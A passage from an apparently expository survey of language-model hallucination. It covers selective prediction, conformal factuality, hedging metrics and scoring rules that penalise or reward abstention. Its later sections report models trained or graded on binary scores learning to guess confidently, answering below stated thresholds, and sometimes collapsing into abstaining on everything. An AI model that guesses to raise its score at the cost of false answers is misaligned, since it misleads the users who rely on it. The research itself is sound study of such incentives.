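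The method keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For every question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights and answers if the answer's score is at least that threshold. A thumbs-down on an answer with a score of 0.7 counts against every threshold up to 0.7, because each of them would have let that answer through. If the system abstains, it gets no feedback on the answer, but every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain, so the method can give all of them the same small penalty. Updating many thresholds at once lets the method learn much faster than updating one at a time.

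Lee and colleagues bound selective risk over the whole run. Their bound exceeds the target by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ questions and grows as coverage falls. For 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the excess is about 7.5 percentage points if the system answers everything and about 14 if it answers half. A 10% target at 50% coverage therefore guarantees only that selective risk is at most about 24%.

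In experiments, the method did much better than that. On 30,000 search queries from Natural Questions with a target of 20%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a selective risk of 18.1%, compared with 28.2% when it answered everything. The method also works on individual claims from longer answers. With a target of 30%, it withheld 68% of a smaller model's claims, and 25% of the rest were wrong, down from 48%.

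Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it gives and the questions can change arbitrarily, no method that ever answers can guarantee that selective risk stays below the target at all times. The first answer after a change may be wrong, and the system could not have predicted this from anything that came before. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, despite looking like the opposite, because they allow risk to exceed the target by some amount, which leaves room for such errors.

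### One question at a time

A guarantee for the average question can hide large differences in error rates between types of question. Lee and colleagues mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions in various proportions and set a target selective risk of 10%. When four in five questions came from TriviaQA, GPT-5.4's overall selective risk was 7.0%. Across the different mixtures, however, the risk was about 5–7% on TriviaQA and 16–21% on Natural Questions. Someone who asked only questions from the harder dataset would have received wrong answers at nearly twice the target rate, even though the system as a whole met the target.

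A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each of a few known groups of questions, given enough labelled examples from each. Going all the way down to individual questions is impossible without further assumptions. Take the schoolteacher's birthday, and suppose the calibration set doesn't include it. As with any unseen fact that follows no rule, whatever date the system names is false in some world that fits all the data. A guarantee that selective risk is at most 5% on this particular question, in every possible world, therefore means never answering it. (A 5% cap on the joint error rate would let the system answer one time in twenty, at random.)

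Vladimir Vovk, and later Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, proved a general limit on conformal methods, which output a set of possible answers. If inputs almost never repeat and nothing is known about the data, these methods can give a guarantee for each individual input only by outputting sets too large to be useful. Smaller sets are possible if one assumes, for example, that similar questions have similar error rates, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

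### New questions and unreliable graders

Thresholds calibrated on one dataset often miss their risk target on another. Kotte ran 16 such tests, and 14 exceeded the 10% target. Adjusting the threshold as feedback came in also led to 14 failures. A monitor that also received the right answers to the questions the system had declined never exceeded the target, because it abstained whenever it could not certify the risk, but few deployed systems have a source of right answers for every question. Terven and colleagues saw a similar failure in a selector that had no formal guarantee. It had done well on TriviaQA, but when they applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, it scored worse than a system that always abstains.

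The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as an error. For Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the language model itself to compare its answers with the correct ones. They checked 100 of its judgments by hand, found four mistakes, and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. A 5% target therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 10%. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the automatic grader agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. The remaining 8.3% is nearly as large as the error rate that a 10% target allows. When Lee and colleagues flipped 20% of the feedback at random, GPT-5.4's selective risk on Natural Questions rose from 18.1% to 22.9%, above the 20% target.

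### Compatibility with the impossibility theorems

These guarantees don't contradict the proofs that language models must err, because selective prediction permits a small rate of errors and doesn't count abstentions as errors. With the 10% target and the expected match count, Gemini Pro answered 7.1% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly and abstained on 65.3%. If those abstentions counted as errors, its error rate would be 72.4%.

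The computability limits of Imamura and of Panigrahy and Sharan apply to systems that are never wrong. A system with a 1% error target can be wrong about its own Gödel program every time and still meet the target, if such programs are rare enough among the questions it gets.

The lower bound of Kalai and colleagues covers models that can answer "I don't know", but it applies in full only to a model whose abstention rate is close to that of its training data. Making the model abstain when its score falls below a threshold can move its abstention rate away from that of the data. Suppose a calibrated model gives a date of birth for every person, and 20% of the dates are wrong. If its score separates the birthdays it has learned from those it is guessing, a threshold can remove the errors by making it abstain on one question in five. If the score is unrelated to correctness, meeting a 5% target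 for the joint error rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) requires abstaining on three quarters of the questions, and 20% of the remaining answers are still wrong. Meeting a 5% target for selective risk (wrong answers as a share of answers given) would require abstaining on every question.

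## Hedged, vague and incomplete answers

Selective prediction sorts responses into right, wrong and withheld. Some responses fit none of these categories, such as a biography of the schoolteacher that describes her career correctly but gets her birthday wrong, or an answer that gives her birthday as "in autumn" or "probably 30 September". How a grader handles such responses can change the same model's error rate from 2% to 33%.

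### Errors per claim and errors per response

Suppose a model writes biographies of 20 claims each, and every claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. Its error rate per claim is 2%. The chance that all 20 claims are true is only $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. If one false claim makes the whole biography an error, the error rate is therefore 33%. With 40 claims it would be 55%, even though the model is just as accurate on each claim. For 95% of the 20-claim biographies to be entirely true, the model could get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

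Real errors are rarely independent. If all the false claims come from a few biographies in which the model has confused two people with the same name, 98% of its biographies could be flawless. If no biography contains more than one false claim, only 60% are flawless. An error rate of 2% per claim can therefore mean that anywhere from 2% to 40% of responses contain an error.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) breaks a generated text into "atomic facts" and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, count whole responses instead. When they had GPT-4 write about people from the FActScore dataset, only about a quarter of the texts were free of claims they judged false or unverifiable. Kalai and Vempala's bound for calibrated models assumes that each document contains at most one factoid, so the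 choice between counting claims and counting responses doesn't arise.

Scoring a response by the share of its claims that are supported favours short answers, since a model that writes one safe sentence per person can score 100%. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of completeness. If a source supports $S$ of a response's $N$ claims, and the reader wants $K$ supported claims, their score F1@K is the harmonic mean of $S/N$ and $\min(S/K, 1)$. With $K = 20$, a response with only five claims, all supported, scores 0.4, while one with 18 supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 0.9.

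### Backing off to a vaguer answer

A model can also become more reliable by being less specific. Everyone born on 30 September was born in autumn, so "in autumn" is at least as likely to be true as "30 September". For a model that knows nothing about the schoolteacher, the chances are roughly these:

| Answer | Chance of being true |
|---|---|
| "30 September" | 0.3% |
| "In autumn" | 25% |
| "In the second half of the year" | 50% |
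| "Not in February" | 92% |
| "On some day of the year" | 100% |

This model can meet a selective risk target of at most 10% on birthdays, with full coverage, by answering "not in February" every time.

Vague answers can replace "I don't know" in the arguments against the impossibility proofs. If the valid set in the theorems of Xu and colleagues also contained everything that the right answer entails, a model that always gave the same tautology would never err. The lower bound for calibrated models also permits a model that answers every question about a birthday with "on some day of the year", because the model's miscalibration term $\delta$ is 1 if the training data always give exact dates.

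Imamura's limits for yes-or-no questions do not change, because the only answer less specific than both "Yes" and "No" is no answer at all.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto turned backing off into a procedure with a guarantee. They call an answer correct if a reference text entails it. For example, a reference that places Abraham Lincoln's birth at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, entails the answer "Kentucky". Every reference entails an answer that makes no claims. The procedure, *conformal factuality*, makes an answer less specific by deleting claims from it:

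1. GPT-4 answers the question, and a further prompt makes it split the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. The most successful method has GPT-4 write five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. For each of $n$ calibration questions, people judge the claims. The procedure then finds the lowest safe threshold for that answer, meaning that only true claims remain at this threshold and at every higher one.
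4. It sorts the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

Suppose an answer about the schoolteacher states that she taught in the village for thirty years (a score of 5), retired in 2009 (4), was born on 30 September (2) and has two sons (1). If only the birthday is wrong, the threshold for this answer has to be above 2, so the procedure also deletes the true claim that she has two sons.

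The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower bound requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. The upper bound also requires the final merging step to leave the claims unchanged. With 49 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.2$, the procedure picks the 40th-lowest threshold. The new question's own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. In 40 cases out of 50, it is no higher than the chosen threshold, and all the remaining claims are true.

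An answer with all its claims removed counts as a success, so the guarantee limits the joint error rate, meaning the share of all responses that contain an error. Conformal abstention gives the same kind of guarantee for whole answers. Neither limit bounds selective risk, which is the error rate among only the responses that still make claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the procedure on 50 questions from each of three datasets:

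| Dataset | Fully true before | Fully true after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

They judged the claims themselves after finding many mistakes in earlier annotations by crowd workers. They accepted subjective claims and rejected unverifiable ones, so a biography could fail because of a claim that nobody had shown to be false. They repeatedly split the questions in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The share of fully true answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits.

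Deleting the false parts of an answer does not always leave a useful one. One of the mathematics problems was to compute $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the sign of the middle term wrong and arrived at $3i$ instead of $i$. It never produced a correct total, so the filtered answer gave the correct values of the other two terms but no total, which still counts as a success under the definition of conformal factuality.

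The procedure can also delete a step that later steps depend on. The rest may still be true, but a reader can no longer see why. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

Mohri and Hashimoto also considered a weaker requirement, that at least a certain share of the remaining claims be true. Under this requirement, deleting a true claim can turn a success into a failure. For example, an answer with nine true claims out of ten meets a 90% requirement, but deleting one of the true claims lowers the share to about 89%. In their experiments, the weaker requirement brought only small gains.

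*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims instead of deleting them. For example, it could change "born on 30 September" in a biography to "born in autumn", where conformal factuality would remove the claim. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, answers became more reliable as they became less specific, so a developer can choose how much detail to give up. But a reader may not realize that "in autumn" reflects doubt, since someone who knew the exact date could give the same answer.

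### Three ways to grade "probably"

A hedged answer keeps the specific detail and adds a warning that it may be wrong. The simplest way to grade "probably 30 September" is to ignore "probably" and mark only the date. The answer then gets the same grade as the date alone, so hedging doesn't improve a model's score.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes "I don't know". Only 35% of the recent papers it surveyed use such a definition. It also re-evaluated 14 methods for dealing with hallucinations on two language models and found that they mostly measure expressed uncertainty. The methods gave higher hallucination scores to expressions of uncertainty than to confident errors. They may therefore flag a model's honest admissions of uncertainty and miss its confident errors.

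The second way to grade a hedge is to look at many answers together. If readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance, a model uses the word correctly when about 70% of the answers it hedges with "probably" are true. This property is called *linguistic calibration*.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests a model's expressions of confidence by their effect on readers. A reader sees a long text in which the model says how confident it is in various claims, then estimates the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. The text is well calibrated if those estimates match how often the answers are right. Collecting human estimates for training would have been expensive, so the researchers trained their model with cheaper substitutes and evaluated it with human readers. Readers of its texts made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of texts by models trained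 only for factuality, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and to biographies, a task the model had not been trained on.

Long answers can also be partly right. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) therefore grades correctness on several levels, for instance from 0 to 5, and compares the probability the model assigns to each level with the probability an evaluator assigns to it. A model can then give a mediocre answer and still be well calibrated, if its probabilities match the evaluator's.

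*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* illustrates a weakness of calibration with a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help a user decide which answers to check.

### Matching the words to the model's own uncertainty

The third way compares the hedge with the model's own behaviour. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calls a response *faithful* if the confidence it expresses matches how consistently the model gives that answer. To measure this, one asks the model the same question repeatedly. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of these answers that don't contradict it. The claim's *decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give it on the basis of the wording alone, and in practice another language model estimates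 this. For a response with a set of claims $A(R)$,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|A(R)|}\sum_{A \in A(R)} \bigl|\,\text{decisiveness}(A) - \text{confidence}(A)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model is asked for the schoolteacher's birthday and names 30 September in six attempts out of ten, so its confidence in that date is 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, the answer "probably 30 September" has a faithfulness of 0.9. A flat "30 September", which readers take as certain, has a faithfulness of 0.6. Neither score depends on the schoolteacher's real birthday.

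If the model names 30 September every time, an unhedged answer is perfectly faithful but wrong. The paper calls this an honest mistake and still counts it as a hallucination because the error is confident. Only more knowledge can remove such errors.

The case for hedging depends on how much a model loses by abstaining. In a simulation with 25,000 artificial answers, a model with well-calibrated confidence scores was wrong 25% of the time. Lowering its joint error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its correct answers, and about 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong. The loss was this large because many right and wrong answers had similar scores. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 71% of the time. Published results on this measure for factual questions mostly lie between 70% and 85%. Even at 85%, the model would lose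 about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at 95% or more.

A model that hedges can keep all its answers. Suppose it has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Abstaining on all 100 would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers. Hedging keeps the 60 correct answers, and the 40 wrong ones no longer count as hallucinations because the model did not assert them confidently.

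This definition also has a trivial solution, since a model that hedges every answer makes no confident errors. Requiring faithfulness rules that out for questions the model answers consistently, because "probably Canberra" is unfaithful if the model names Canberra every time. But faithfulness doesn't require accuracy. A model that picks a random date for every birthday and labels each one a wild guess is perfectly faithful and never hallucinates in this sense, but it is almost as uninformative as a model that always abstains.

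Current models are far from faithful. On a version of the measure that weights every level of confidence equally, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled answers from a model, added hedges that reflected how much the answers varied, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This made the hedging more faithful across several models and question-answering datasets. The method aims to leave the model's answers unchanged, so a grader who ignores hedges would see no improvement, while one who counts only confident errors could see a large one.

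Training data that teach a model to express doubt have to fit what that particular model knows. If they teach it to express doubt about a fact it knows, the doubt is unfaithful, and what the model knows can change during training. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, without using its own uncertainty.

*MetaFaith* (2025) compares prompts that plainly instruct models to express uncertainty with prompts that ask them to do so genuinely or as a human would. It separately measures how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. A model can faithfully report high confidence in a false belief, so faithful reporting doesn't guarantee that confidence matches accuracy.

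### Defining hallucination and omission

These rules differ partly because researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter examined how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in systems that turn data into text. He proposed a logic-based synthesis and concluded that all current thinking about hallucination has limitations.

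Entailment is enough to classify the simple cases. A text adds nothing to the data if the data entail it, and leaves nothing out if it entails the data. If the data give the schoolteacher's birthday as 12 October, the answer "in autumn" omits the exact date but is not a hallucination. It is much less clear whether that date supports or contradicts "probably 30 September", because the hedged answer describes someone's knowledge as well as the birthday.

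*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) identifies three things one has to specify before calling anything a hallucination: the world the response is supposed to describe, the inputs the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a parish newsletter that misprints the schoolteacher's birthday, 12 October, as 21 October. A summary with the correct date would contradict the newsletter, and one that repeated the misprint would be false. Which one contains the hallucination depends on whether the summary is supposed to describe the newsletter or the schoolteacher.

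### When withholding knowledge is a cost

Karpowicz's impossibility theorem, first published in 2025 and since revised, counts omissions as part of the error. Let $K(r)$ be the facts that a response asserts, $T$ the truth about the question, and $\nu$ a measure of the size of a set of facts. The "hallucination cost" of the response is

$$J = \nu\bigl(K(r)\,\triangle\,T\bigr),$$

where $\triangle$ stands for everything that belongs to one of the two sets but not to both. If the truth consists of ten facts of equal weight, a response with six of them and one falsehood of the same weight has a cost of 5. "I don't know" has a cost of 10.

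The theorem itself is about how the parts of a model combine what they know. Karpowicz treats these parts as bidders in an auction. They might be attention heads, the components that determine how earlier words influence the next one. Each part holds some knowledge and submits a report, and a fixed rule turns the reports into a response. The response has a certain value for each part, and the rule also assigns each part a payment, which can be negative. Karpowicz sets four conditions:

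| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No part can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report |
| Conservation | The payments add up to zero |
| Participation | No part with relevant knowledge ends up worse off than zero |
| Optimality | The response has the highest total value for the parts, minus the hallucination cost, that the available knowledge allows |

Conservation is supposed to express that a model cannot create knowledge from nothing. According to the theorem, no rule meets all four conditions if the parts' knowledge is *contested*, which roughly means that all the parts share some relevant fact.

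The proof uses a known result from economics, by which truthfulness and optimality determine each part's payment except for an amount that does not depend on its own report. With two parts, whose reports are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the payments can add up to zero only if there are functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ such that

$$h_1(\theta_2) + h_2(\theta_1) = \Omega(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

In a simple version with a fixed hallucination cost, $\Omega$ is the amount of knowledge in the two reports combined, apart from a constant. On the left-hand side, a change in one part's report has the same effect whatever the other part reports. But if both parts hold the same fact, including it in one report adds 1 to $\Omega$ when the other report omits it and 0 when the other report includes it. No choice of $h_1$ and $h_2$ can reproduce this difference. If the parts hold different facts, including each one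 adds 1 in either case, and the payments can balance.

The obstacle in this example is redundancy. Neither part is ignorant or mistaken, and they don't disagree about anything.

An earlier version of the theorem covered every question with at least two relevant facts, but the current one covers only contested knowledge. Karpowicz notes that the obstacle also disappears if some available response expresses the whole relevant truth, as "12 October" does for the schoolteacher's birthday, or if honesty has to be the best policy only on average, given shared expectations about the parts' knowledge. The proof never uses the participation condition, so it does not depend on whether parts with relevant knowledge are better off taking part.

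A companion theorem covers a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each part scores the possible next words, and the model adds up these scores to get its probabilities. Karpowicz's accounting rule assigns each part $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that its own scores would give to a chosen word. It adds these amounts and subtracts the corresponding amount for the combined scores. The result is always positive, so the parts' total never equals the combined amount.

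In a toy example, the model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", to which it gives a probability of 31.6%, and the imbalance is 5.56. Treating two of the parts as one would change the imbalance without changing the model's output. Karpowicz therefore states that the imbalance depends on how the parts are counted and does not show that an answer is false or unsupported.

That makes it hard to read either theorem as a limit on reliability. The first shows that certain payments cannot add up to zero, and the same mathematics applies to neighbours sharing the cost of a street lamp, a case that involves no hallucination. The theorem applies to hallucination only if balanced payments represent the absence of invented knowledge, an interpretation that the proof does not establish.

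The first theorem also depends on penalizing omissions. If the hallucination cost and the parts' values counted only false content, an empty response would be optimal whatever the parts reported. With all payments set to zero, no part could gain by misreporting and none would end up with a negative payoff, so a model that always gave an empty response would meet all four conditions.

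## When a scoring rule makes guessing better than abstaining

When developers use a test to compare models, the test's definition of error can affect how the models behave. Most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. They argue that this rewards guessing, and that hallucinations persist in deployed models because developers use such scores to choose and train models.

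### Why abstaining is never optimal

Suppose a question has a finite set of plausible responses. The grader gives each response 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0, and accepts at least one response. The model may not know which responses the grader accepts, but it has beliefs about this. Let $p(r)$ be the probability, according to those beliefs, that the grader accepts response $r$. Because the grader always accepts something,

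$$\sum_r p(r) \geq 1.$$

Abstentions contribute nothing to this sum, so some other response has a probability above zero of being marked correct. That probability is its expected score, while an abstention always scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

Guessing can raise a model's score only slightly. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions about birthdays. The first abstains on the remaining 400, and the second gives a random date for each. The second will get about one of the 400 right, so it scores roughly 601 instead of 600 but gives about 399 false answers. Kalai and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their 2025 preprint to argue that a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests on which the guessing model scores higher.

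The proof holds only if wrong answers carry no penalty and the grader never accepts an abstention, so it doesn't apply to a question whose official answer is "nobody can tell from this information". If the grader accepts only an exact date, "in autumn" earns no points either, so a model can score only by giving a specific date.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - (1-p)L$. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

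$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The number $t$ is the correctness threshold. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) corrects it to 3.) A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if the penalty is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3. This is Chow's rule with a loss of $1-t$ for abstaining.

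A model with no information about the schoolteacher's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly, so abstaining is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1/364 of a point. Much larger penalties change whether guessing is better only when the model has some evidence for its answer.

A test can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. It then gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Here are three models on 100 questions with a threshold of 0.75:

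| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Points with a penalty of 3 | Points with a reward of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 82.5 |
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | −20 | 70 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

Subtracting 75 from a value in the last column and multiplying by 4 gives the value in the column before it. In general, a score of $s$ per question on the reward scale corresponds to $(s-t)/(1-t)$ on the penalty scale. The two rules always rank models in the same order and favour the same decisions, but the gaps between scores differ in size. At a threshold of 0.9, a lead of 0.10 on the penalty scale is a lead of 0.01 on the reward scale.

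### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, questions that state how the grader will score errors and abstentions. With a *closed rubric*, the prompt contains only the question, so a model has to guess how much an error matters. This varies a great deal. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Students usually know whether an exam deducts points for wrong answers and use this to decide whether to guess. An open rubric gives a model the same information.

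To test the idea, they ran an experiment on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, which they published in *Nature* in April 2026. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since superseded. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
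2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

With an open rubric and no penalty, the prompt tells the model never to abstain. In that case the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The table shows average scores without and with the check:

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
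|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The second column uses a penalty of 1, so its score is accuracy minus the error rate, and subtracting it from the first column gives the error rate. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from about 28% to about 9%. Out of every 100 questions, the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, but ordinary accuracy reflects only the loss of the right ones.

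The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the prompt doesn't mention it. At a penalty of 1, stating the penalty in the prompt raised every model's score even without the check, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The gains in the third column come from a different procedure, picking the better of two answers, which involves no abstention.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by always abstaining. The prompt had told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold, which was 75% for the first penalty and 90% for the second. With $C$ right answers, $W$ wrong ones and a penalty of $L$, the total $C - LW$ is negative exactly when the share of right answers among those given, $C/(C+W)$, is below that threshold. The models therefore answered with less accuracy than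 the prompt required, which Kalai and colleagues interpret as strong overconfidence. In all cases but one, however, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they did not ignore the rule.

They also reran the comparison between GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction never to abstain:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
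|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models have to guess, the newer one is slightly more accurate. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini gave about six more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones. So its accuracy was lower on the plain questions because it declined to give answers that would have been wrong about nine times out of ten.

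### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score higher than the rest of the group. Suppose a group consists of one false answer and one "I don't know". If both score 0, training favors neither, but if the false answer scores −1, training favors abstaining. If both score 0 and the group also contains a correct answer, training discourages abstaining because the correct answer scores higher. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while a version that gave false answers −1 preserved it.

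In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and varied the penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model was wrong about 15% of the time and hardly ever abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained every time.

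They also trained a larger model on competition mathematics, while Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point in both studies:

| Model and task | Points for a wrong answer | Points for an abstention | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
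| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | −1 | 0 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | −10 | 0 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, medicine | before training | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | no such option |
| Qwen-3-4B, medicine | −1 | 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medicine | before training | – | 46.8% | 53.2% | no such option |
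| Granite-3.3-2B, medicine | −1 | 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medicine | −1 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced it by about 26 points. The medical results are less precise because the test set had only around 100 questions. There, Qwen-3-4B's share of right answers fell by 19.5 points and its share of wrong answers by 22, so many of its abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

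Granite's total abstention was reasonable under this reward, because always abstaining earned 0.3 per question, whereas the untrained model's answers would have earned −0.06. A model this inaccurate can do better than abstaining only if it can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Training can also push a model into abstaining before it has learned which questions it could answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so nearly every comparison favours abstaining. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so comparing them does not change the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies this kind of collapse.

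The opposite problem occurred when Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics. The model almost never abstained to begin with, so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce, and after training it abstained on none of the test questions. They then added a preliminary stage that taught it to say "I don't know", using data in which abstentions replaced a random 30% of the right answers. After that, it abstained on 39% of problems. Compared with the untrained model, errors fell from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%.

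A reward with only two values can also encourage abstention if it penalizes only falsehoods. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that penalizes any response with incorrect content, and found that models learned to abstain when uncertain.

In early experiments with three models and two sets of factual questions, Terven and colleagues compared models trained with a reward that penalizes errors to models trained with one that gives points only for correct answers. When errors were penalized in scoring, the first group did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. But it scored higher than always abstaining in only one case, Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA.

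### Training on thresholds and stated confidence

A single model used in many situations would need to adjust to whatever threshold the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model by varying the penalty. It abstained more as the penalty rose, but the effect was weak, and models trained for a single penalty did better.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on prompts with three thresholds. In one version, the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt, while in the other it always used 0.75. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the second, so matching the reward to the prompt gave no visible extra control over coverage. One reason is that when all the sampled responses to a question are definite answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences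 between the rewards stay the same.

Moon trained the openly available model OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5 it answered 31% of questions. It should have answered more at 0.3, a threshold that was not used in training, but it answered only 17%. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. After training at four thresholds instead of two, the model answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same line still made it answer nearly everything.

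The alternative is to train a model to output its probability of being right, and to apply the threshold outside the model. When Moon tried this with OLMo 3, two of three training runs produced a model that output 29% confidence for about 99% of answers. The training worked better with Qwen2.5-7B, where a confidence threshold of 0.75 gave a score of 0.074 on the penalty scale, slightly above the score for always abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics. With no penalty for errors, models trained to abstain matched a model trained to output its confidence, and with a penalty they outscored it.

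### Whether models follow a stated threshold

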